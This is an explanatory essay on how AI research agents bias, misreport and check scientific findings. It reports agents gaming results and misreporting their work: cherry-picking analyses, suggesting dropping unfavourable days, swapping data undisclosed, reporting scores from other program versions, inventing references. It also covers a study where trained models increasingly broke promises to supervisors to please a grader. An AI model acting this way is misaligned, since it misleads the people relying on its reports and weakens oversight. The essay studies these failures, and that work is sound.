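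AI agents can reach opposite results from the same data just because their prompts state opposite beliefs. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each prompt contained a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the dispute and asked for a rigorous analysis, but not for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see the results of earlier rounds, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. Twenty agents worked from each belief on each question.

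Human researchers who favoured immigration and those who opposed it had earlier reached estimates of its effect on welfare support that differed by 0.028 on average, or 2.8 percentage points of support for each percentage-point rise in the share of immigrants. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, about 72% of the human gap. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any connection between immigration and welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, which can only have come from choices in the analysis.

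The two sides had nearly identical results after the first round. The gap grew as the agents decided which models to try next, and grew again when they picked one to report. In one log, an agent with the anti-immigration prompt found a negative association in a simple model and took it as evidence. An agent with the opposite prompt found almost the same association, attributed it to differences between countries, and added adjustments. Ferman and Finamor found the same uneven checking in job applicants. It was seldom visible in the agents' finished reports, and an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them.

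Another study of the same immigration question found agents harder to sway. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. An anti-immigration belief in the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their conclusions. But when explicitly told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. With that instruction, Claude Code no longer applied a rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant.

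The two studies probably disagree partly because of what the agents had to report. Miao's agents each picked one model out of 100, so a belief could easily influence the choice, while Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the models their agents ran. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in Miao's study appeared before the agents made their final choice. The studies also used different versions of the AI models underlying the agents.

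Agents may favour significant results even when nobody has asked them to support a particular conclusion. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents redid an analysis in which they could measure employment in four ways. They chose each measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result, and their p-values bunched just below 0.05. Habit also played a part, since the agents chose one measure, non-managers counted in full-time equivalents, 39% of the time even when another gave a more significant result.

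In ordinary use, the pressure often comes from the user. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some experimenters asked the agent whether any seven-day period showed a significant result. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing the days with unfavourable results.

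An agent can also be asked to find no effect. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 units of vitamin D in the blood. The second reported an effect of about zero, but its margin of error, converted to the same units, ran from −0.050 to 0.060, which included the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect an effect of that size, which is much easier than showing that there is no effect.

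Some evidence suggests that agents don't always push towards a positive finding. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two agent-run projects. Seven of the 11 people who gave predictions expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick, but a review of the logs and code found no sign of either. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on those results too early, which would be closer to what Ioannidis calls reverse bias. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents p-hack or cherry-pick.

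### Picking the best result and easing the task

Some selective reporting comes from how developers connect a system's parts. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so the underlying models could not have seen the answers in training.

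Machine learning researchers normally set aside *test data* for one final measurement. If they use it to choose between methods, the winner's score will be too high, just as it is when a psychologist reports only the best of ten outcome measures. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst on every score. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the worst training results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. The developers had given the selection step access to the test scores, so this bias would exist even if the language model had no preference of its own.

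The systems also sometimes replaced the task with an easier one. When asked to choose four of 20 datasets, The AI Scientist v2 took 18% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. That share rose to 47% when the prompt listed the best previous score on each dataset. Agent Laboratory did not favor easy datasets, but it took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% in four of 20 runs. It had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, though it had not trained on the test data. The final papers sometimes failed to mention the change of data, so a reader would believe that the system had solved the original problem. Agent Laboratory also changed the data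 in two of its 20 runs, and the reason recorded in one log was faster training or prototyping.

Agents' choice of metrics looks more careless than biased. The AI Scientist v2 was given two equally valid measures of accuracy, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used others, such as its error on the training data. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the prompt listed first. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the more flattering measure. Such arbitrary choices make results hard to compare, but unlike many researchers' choices, they don't consistently favour the hypothesis.

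### The Chain-of-Evidence audit

Agents also report things that never happened. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 machine-written papers at Google. Five systems, all using the same Google model, had each written 15 papers on problems in computer engineering, such as sending data cheaply between cloud servers. The auditors' standard, *Chain-of-Evidence*, requires a recorded link from every claim to its source. They reran each program to see whether it gave the reported score, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched for every reference, and compared each paper's method section with its code. Language models did much of the checking, and people then confirmed every failure in the first three checks and a sample of the judgements in the fourth.

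| System | Scores that matched on a rerun | Papers that broke the task's rules | References that do not exist | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
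| ScientistOne (Google's own) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Only some of the failed reruns involve exaggeration. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because files were missing, and others produced different results because of chance variation or a modified scoring program. The AI Scientist v2's writing model received results from every stage of the project, and in four of the system's seven failures it reported a score from a different version of the program. One of those four papers reported 25.39 when the submitted code scored 22.79, while another understated its result.

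Unsupported claims were most common in the method sections. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its papers in separate phases, and the writing agent has no access to the program's logic, so it invented names and descriptions for algorithms that the code did not contain. Invented references had a similar cause. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher produced them from the model's memory, while the systems that retrieved references from databases had few or none. A human author who described an experiment that never took place would usually know it, but one component of these systems can write a false description without any intent to deceive.

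The comparison between systems deserves some caution, because Google designed ScientistOne to meet the standard that its own audit measures, and also adapted the rival systems to the tasks. Meng and colleagues attribute most of The AI Scientist v2's rule violations to its poor fit with the tasks, and advise leaving it out of comparisons on rule-breaking and method descriptions. The evaluations of teaching programmes showed how much a developer's involvement can matter. Google's publicity contains a small example. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) says that rival systems described simple code as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", but in the full paper that description comes from the one ScientistOne paper that failed the check.

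### Wrong conclusions from real experiments

An agent can report its experiments accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the research questions behind published machine learning findings, without the original designs or conclusions, and asking them to rediscover the findings. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long input. The known answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

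The benchmark breaks the agent's conclusion into separate claims and compares them with the published ones. It calculates an F1 score, which is high only if most of the agent's claims are right and together they cover most of the published findings. The best agent scored below 50 out of 100, and scores varied greatly between runs of the same agent. These agents used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

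Most of the failures came from planning the research and forming the conclusion, not from writing or running the code. Rerunning the code would not reveal these errors.

### Where an agent's stake comes from

A researcher may want a positive result for the sake of a publication, a job or a favourite theory. Training can give an AI agent a similar incentive. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If the grader can't distinguish a sound finding from one that only looks sound, training will reward both.

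A model that follows its grader is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intended, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. If the copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows. The documents had to describe both parties' preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

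Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. They began with matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

The next experiment tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, a version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78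 during training.

The increase was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main coding tests, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not explain the result. None of the tests involved a scientific finding, so applying the result to research is an inference. The result suggests that an agent's stake depends on what its graders reward. An agent would have a reason to produce polished positive findings if its graders approved of them, and to report failure honestly if they rewarded that instead.

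In Google's audit, an AI reviewer gave the papers from five systems average scores of 2.5 to 3.1 out of 4 for clarity, but 1.1 to 2.3 for soundness. The systems may have learned in training to please readers, but separating coding from writing, as AutoResearchClaw does, would have a similar effect.

Agents differ from researchers in how long a stake in a result lasts and who shares it. A researcher can stay attached to a theory for decades, but colleagues may favor different theories. An agent loses a belief that came from its prompt when the prompt changes. A preference from training is present in every copy of the model, and the operator may not know about it. The operator also has a career or a product to protect, and can decide which of the agent's results to release.

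### Advantages over human teams, and new risks

Agents can keep a complete record of their work. Miao and colleagues could follow the gap from round to round because they had a log of every model the agents tried, whereas studies of human analysts usually have only the final report. Logs also help outsiders spot flawed work. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify flawed projects, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% with the logs and code.

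Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems and found that outsiders often don't get those records. Only 38% of the systems had any reported check that their findings were new. Nine feed their results into the next round of work without a human, but only one of those had an outside check within that loop, and that system predates language-model agents. The survey's figures are approximate, because a second reader agreed less often with the judgements about novelty and autonomy than with those about which files were public.

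Agents are also good at exact reruns. Alizadeh and colleagues had two agents reproduce the immigration article that Breznau's human teams had worked on. With the original code, both matched the published coefficients, apart from a typographical error in the article. Most of the human teams with the code had missed at least some of the numbers. An agent's own decisions are less repeatable, so although anyone can rerun the code it wrote, a new run of the agent may produce different code. Given identical instructions, Claude Code tried anywhere from 14 to 107 models per run.

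An agent has no reputation to lose by admitting a mistake, which may have made it easier for the agents in the two case studies to abandon their first claims. But cost limits how many analyses a biased human researcher can try, and agents largely remove that limit. In Miao's study, an analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Finding and then confirming an effect that doesn't exist takes 80 attempts on average, which would cost about $134, not counting the new data each attempt needs.

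Fa and Culjak argue that this makes data analysis different from programming, where agents have been successful. Each new version of a program has to pass tests, so repeated attempts tend to remove errors. But analyzing the same data again adds another plausible explanation unless someone collects evidence that could rule it out.

Copying is the other new risk. AutoResearchClaw came with a list of important papers that gave one real paper a made-up title, and the system inserted the false reference into all three of its papers on one problem. Three runs of one system are not independent in the way that three human teams are, and three such teams would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

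Different models can share a flaw too. When Alizadeh's agents combined several survey questions into a single measure of support for social policy, Claude Code and Codex departed from human practice in the same direction, even though they come from different companies. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, measured how often one kind of flaw carries over from one model to the next. They asked models to identify AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, which they assumed people had written because the reviews predate public chatbots. Some prompts and settings still led a model to flag at least 3% of the reviews. In 26.1% of those cases, the next model released repeated the error under the same prompt and settings. Those were prompts and settings that a researcher might choose to get a desired result. Mistakes that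 models learn from the same training text may carry over more often.

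## How well do AI agents catch their own errors?

When an agent reports that it verified a result, it may have reread its reasoning, rerun its code, or checked the result against a rule it cannot influence, such as a program that accepts only valid proofs. Rereading takes the least work and is the most likely to pass a false finding.

### Rereading an answer

In 2023, models that reviewed their own answers tended to make them worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which prevented it from replacing a right answer with a wrong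 one.

Solving a problem from scratch worked better than reviewing an earlier answer. An early version of GPT-3.5 solved each problem nine times, and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. Voting removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but not those the model makes nearly every time.

Newer models gain more from rereading their answers, though mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models a long logical formula and asked for true or false values that would satisfy it. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution, and rereading removed about two thirds of the errors. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On hard multiple-choice reasoning questions,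 the same model corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its score fell slightly.

Stronger models show the same pattern. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about two thirds of a set of expert-level questions wrong, so it had plenty of errors to correct. Rereading its answers raised its score by only 1.2 percentage points, because it introduced almost as many errors as it fixed.

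One explanation is that models mostly react to visible signs of error. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that when models recovered from a mistake, they had usually hit an open contradiction or a failed check. Models trained to reason at length before answering also rechecked steps when they were merely in doubt, but ordinary models hardly ever did. An error that leads to a plausible answer gives ordinary models nothing to react to. *FoE* (2026) found that even the models trained to reason correct few of their own errors by reflection. They often make fake corrections, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic.

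### The same error in a model's own work and in someone else's

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have the knowledge to correct its own.

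Tsui defined the *blind spot* as the share of a model's ability to correct errors that disappears when the error seems to be the model's own. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's text but from only 28 of the same errors in its own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, which suggests that the models had the ability but did not use it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which consist mainly of polished answers and rarely show anyone making a mistake and then fixing it. Models trained to reason at length, whose examples contain many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

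The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, many of them elementary. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. Some of the errors they missed must be ones they could not recognise in anyone's work, so changing the apparent author can't help with those.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to an agent's daily work. They asked models to fix faults in real software and then rate their own fixes, and used the software's tests to determine which fixes worked. When fixes were presented in a fresh conversation as text from the user, a model would rate a working fix above a broken one about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated a fix it had produced earlier in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote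 and rated the fix in a single reply. The bias raised ratings most for broken fixes, which are the ones a check needs to catch.

More reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias. That seems to conflict with Tsui's result for reasoning models, but Tsui measured whether a model recovered from an error while it was still working, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict on finished work. They also found that telling a model it had written the code made little difference, and that the bias was weaker or absent when the code really came from another model. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on errors it didn't make will therefore overestimate how well it catches its own.

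In other settings, telling a model that it wrote a text can change how it responds. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models received an argument against an answer they had given. On average, they changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model's own earlier work. An agent that rereads its notes may therefore trust them more than it would trust the same words from another source.

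These results suggest that a review should begin in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, though two analyses of one experiment disagree on whether this helps. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommended a fresh session after an experiment with 30 documents containing 150 known errors. Its analysis found a clear advantage over review in the same session, but it tested only the first of several runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data, leaving out one run of uncertain origin, and found no significant difference. The fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, the measure that FIRE-Bench used, and the original session scored 27.1%. A related experiment found that a second round of review raised the number of false alarms by 62%.

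With only 30 documents, the reanalysis could easily have missed a modest benefit, but both scores are poor. A fresh session removes the bias toward earlier work that Khullar and colleagues measured, but it doesn't give the model any knowledge it lacked the first time.

### Preference for familiar text

An agent may also have to choose the best of several answers or drafts, and models can favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked three models to compare summaries of news articles. Each preferred its own summaries to those by people or other models. GPT-4 could pick out its own text 73.5% of the time, and when the researchers trained two models to recognise their own summaries better, their preference for those summaries grew correspondingly.

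AI judges may favor their own text because it is familiar to them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a version of Meta's Llama model predicted each next word with less uncertainty after reading its own text than after reading text by other models. The model showed no such difference before it was trained as a chat assistant. If judges reward text that they find easy to predict, they will tend to give their own text higher scores.

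Recent models still favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical conversations that they and their rivals had produced, and outside judges ranked the same conversations. Only the gap between the two rankings counted as bias, since a model's own work may really be better. The gap favoured the model's own work in all 32 combinations of model and conversation length. Anthropic's Claude Opus gave its own conversations lower marks than the outside judges did, but still ranked them higher against rivals' conversations than the judges did. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the bias was not necessarily smaller in reasoning models.

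However, *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, used leading models as judges and found no strong tendency for them to favour their own families. This may be because judging whether a reply is acceptable depends less on taste than ranking conversations by quality does.

### Checkers that answer "uncertain"

Research claims are harder to judge than school mathematics. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests pipelines in which agents put forward a research claim, criticise it and try to refute it before giving a verdict. It tests five models on biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements about whether an idea is new. The main measure is the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted claims that are false.

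The pipelines rejected or set aside many more true claims. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often answered "uncertain" instead of sorting true claims from false ones, and in many conditions they accepted too few claims for anyone to calculate a false discovery rate. A checker that accepts nothing makes no false discoveries, but it also gives no information. Abstaining is useful only if false claims get an "uncertain" more often than true ones. If both are equally likely to get one, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a reader's belief.

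GPT-5.4 erred in the opposite direction, accepting nearly every claim. Of the claims it accepted, 75% were false, but that figure mostly reflects the share of false claims in the test, since a checker that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to that share. More importantly, a pass from such a checker has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it provides little evidence that a claim is true.

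Repeated self-refinement, in which a model keeps revising in response to its own criticism, raised the false discovery rate in every model tested, probably because revision removes the features that made a claim look doubtful without making it any truer. The models are older than today's best, and the error rates will have changed. But the same pipeline had opposite effects on different models, so a team can't assume that a procedure that made one model cautious will also make its successor cautious.

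### What a rerun can catch

Running the code provides a check that doesn't depend on the model's opinion. If an agent invented a number, or copied it from a different version of the program, a rerun will usually give a different one. This is how the audit of machine-written papers at Google exposed several false scores. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a checker that first matches each claim in a paper to the code that should support it, then runs the code. The matching matters because a program can reproduce a score that has nothing to do with the sentence citing it.

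Rerunning an experiment with different random seeds also reveals unstable results. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method scores 82, against 80 for the standard one. If five more runs give 79, 81, 80, 82 and 78, they average 80, which is no better than the standard method. The agent can do all this without help and without having to judge its own reasoning.

But a rerun repeats every decision built into the code. Several of the worst errors in automated research would survive it:

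- A wrong measure, such as the marking program that rewards long solutions, gives the same wrong answer each time.
- If test questions have leaked into the training data, the model will score just as well on them again, and new seeds won't help.
- If the agent compared its method with a weak or outdated rival, the margin of victory will be perfectly stable.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a run in which an auditing agent caught an outdated record. The system had to find an open problem whose best known result a program could check, and then improve on that result. In a run that took 1 hour and 42 minutes and cost $9.86, it chose the problem of building the largest possible set of code words in which no two have too much in common. The auditing agent found that a public leaderboard already listed larger sets than the record the system was trying to beat. The auditor downloaded one with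 223 words and confirmed that it met the problem's requirements. Without that search, the system could have announced a new record that had already been beaten, and rerunning the work would not have revealed the mistake. In a later run, none of the checks caught a reversed score.

An agent can also get the right number from an experiment but misunderstand why. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes agents that rediscovered known results in simulated physics but defended the wrong mechanism. Reruns would support the result without testing the mechanism.

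Most fully automated systems nevertheless rely on reruns. Of the nine systems that Ding and colleagues found working in a loop without a human, seven used mechanical reruns alone. Reading the full record of the work can catch more errors, but not all of them. In one test reported in *DiscoveryAgent*, audit agents found inflated accuracy figures for rare categories in only seven of nine cases.

### Proofs that a program can check

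In mathematics, an agent can have its proofs checked in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write out every definition and every step of a proof. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean's creator designed it partly to relieve what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a trust bottleneck, since no mathematician can personally check every result they depend on.

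The largest test of this approach so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements in others.

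According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This alone is weak evidence that Lean prevents errors, because a single mistake led to all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code. Better evidence is that Lean's kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign, because such a step does not follow from the previous one.

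It hardly matters who runs this check. The kernel returns the same result for the same file whether a rival mathematician or the agent that wrote the proof runs it, and neither the agent's preference for its own text nor its hope for a particular outcome can affect that result. Anyone who distrusts the agent's report can rerun the check. In terms of the earlier calculation, the bias *b* for this step is close to zero even when the agent checks its own proof.

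Formal proof checking still leaves some practical doubts. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A Lean file can also assume a statement without proving it, so a reader has to check the list of assumptions. The kernel, the program that checks the proof, can have faults too. In 2026 its developers dealt with a *soundness bug*, the kind of fault that can let a false proof through, and an agent that tries everything until something passes might find another. But de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out that users can export a proof and check it independently. A false proof would then have to exploit a fault in both checkers.

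The larger open question is whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers solve *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but allows zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will pass Lean's check.

A slip in the other direction is more dangerous. A version that applied only to powers both above and below 3 would cover no cases, so it would be trivially true. The kernel would accept a proof of it without comparing the code with the paper's title.

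Such gaps between paper and code are common, though not necessarily because anyone made a mistake. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main formal theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who knows only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would believe that the kernel had checked much more than it had.

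Checking the statement of a formally proved theorem can be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The blogger argues that the best evidence that the statement is correct is that the proof passes. This is reasonable for such a delicate theorem, because a wrong definition would probably have made the list incomplete and the statement false. It would be a poor argument for a simple statement, because a slip there can easily make the claim trivial.

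### Claims an agent can settle alone

An agent can settle a claim alone when it can't influence the verdict and a pass means that the claim is true, apart from faults in the checker. Of these checks, only formal proof meets both conditions. Rereading fails the first because the agent gives the verdict itself. The flawed marking program in the planning experiment meets the first because it applies its rule consistently, but fails the second because a high mark doesn't mean better reasoning.

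The rule also explains much of the evidence on rereading. Models corrected themselves well on the logical formulas, whose answers anyone can confirm by substitution. Ding and colleagues draw a similar contrast between two research systems, FunSearch and ChemCrow. FunSearch, which has produced advances in mathematics, keeps only model-written programs that pass an automatic test. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated itself.

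Most findings contain claims of both kinds, so it helps to take them apart:

| Claim | Can the agent settle it alone? |
|---|---|
| This proof establishes this formal statement | Yes, if others can run the checker |
| The formal statement expresses the conjecture | No, someone has to read the definitions |
| The script gives averages of 66 and 60 on this file | Yes, if others can get the script and the file |
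| This set of code words obeys the rules | Yes, if the test covers every rule |
| Nobody has published a larger set | No, a search can miss one |
| Planning improves mathematical reasoning | No, it depends on whether the marks measure reasoning |

Splitting a finding in this way can save outsiders much effort, even if they must still judge part of it. The file with Axiom's statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of code, but a mathematician needs to read only the 5,600 or so that contain the definitions to understand the theorem's statement. Experimental findings are seldom this easy to split, because the doubtful choices are often spread across the data, the measure and the comparison.

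## Can a second AI system serve as the independent replicator?

When an agent can't settle a claim, another party has to test it, and a second AI system is usually the cheapest candidate. To replace an outside team, that system must be able to redo the research and must not make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. AI systems are quickly getting better at redoing research, but it is less clear that their mistakes differ enough, because the most capable models tend to make the same ones.

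### What human teams manage

Human teams often fail to reproduce published results, even with the original data. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, had 67 teams try to reproduce 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report that 58.2% of the articles were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset. When the teams had to start from the raw data and repeat the cleaning and exclusions, the figure fell to 28.4%.

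Better checkers would not have prevented many of these failures, because the raw data were fully available for only 46.3% of the articles. Clear instructions seemed to help. Of the 16 packages whose instructions the teams called clear, 14 were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with about half of the others. But researchers who write clear instructions may also write better code.

The teams found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. In about a quarter of all the articles, a problem could have affected the estimates, their significance or their interpretation. Of 50 preregistered articles, 42 departed from their plans, and 17 of those disclosed none of the departures. A checker who only reruns the code would miss these departures, because finding them requires comparing the article with its plan.

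### How well AI systems reproduce research

In a randomised experiment in 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published article, its data and its code (*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 2026). Some teams could not use AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave the work to ChatGPT. Members of these AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article or look at the code themselves.

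| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found, on average | Minor errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 31 of 33 (94%) | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 32 of 35 (91%) | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 13 of 35 (37%) | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The 37% figure is badly out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and models have since nearly solved CORE-Bench, which tests the same skill. The result for AI-assisted teams may hold for longer. They reproduced the results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, so a successful rerun is weak evidence that anyone has examined the code closely.

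*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) had agents write the code from scratch, because a rerun repeats any bug in the original code. The study used 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. One model extracted the description of the methods from each paper, and an agent received only that description, the data and empty results tables. The agents had to be kept from seeing the published results because agents in earlier versions often copied them.

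The best agent's coefficients had the same sign as the original in 91% of cases, and more than 80% fell within the original's 95% margin of error. These figures leave out results that the agent failed to produce, and guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68% of the signs. The software around the model mattered a lot, as GPT-5.4 matched 91% of the signs with one set of tools and 78% with another. All the models date from early 2026, so current agents should do better.

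Incomplete papers caused more of the discrepancies than the agents' mistakes did. One article did not explain how its data coded political parties, so one agent used code 100 for Democrats and another used 200, the correct code. The agents' results also varied between runs. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of them three times on 20 papers, the overall grade for most tables hardly changed, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly.

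An agent may also have been trained on the published study it is asked to replicate, which would inflate its success rate. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) raises this concern. To check for it, Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before the models' training data ended with five published afterwards. They found no significant difference, but a sample of ten papers could reveal only a large one.

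In the most extensive use of AI for this work so far, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied a single workflow to the published data and code for 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. It also tested how fragile the results were in 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

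A discrepancy may be trivial or sit in an appendix, so the 78% is not the share of articles with wrong conclusions. The figure is at least plausible compared with the 63% of psychology articles in which human teams found a problem. But a flag is informative only if the workflow flags flawed articles more often than sound ones, and the number of flags can't show whether it does.

### From reproduction to replication

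All of these tests used the original data, but an independent replication needs new evidence. Of the eleven systems and benchmarks for automated checking that Kohler and colleagues list, only one has agents look for new data to test a social science claim. New evidence is easier to get in computer science, because an agent can run a new experiment without recruiting people.

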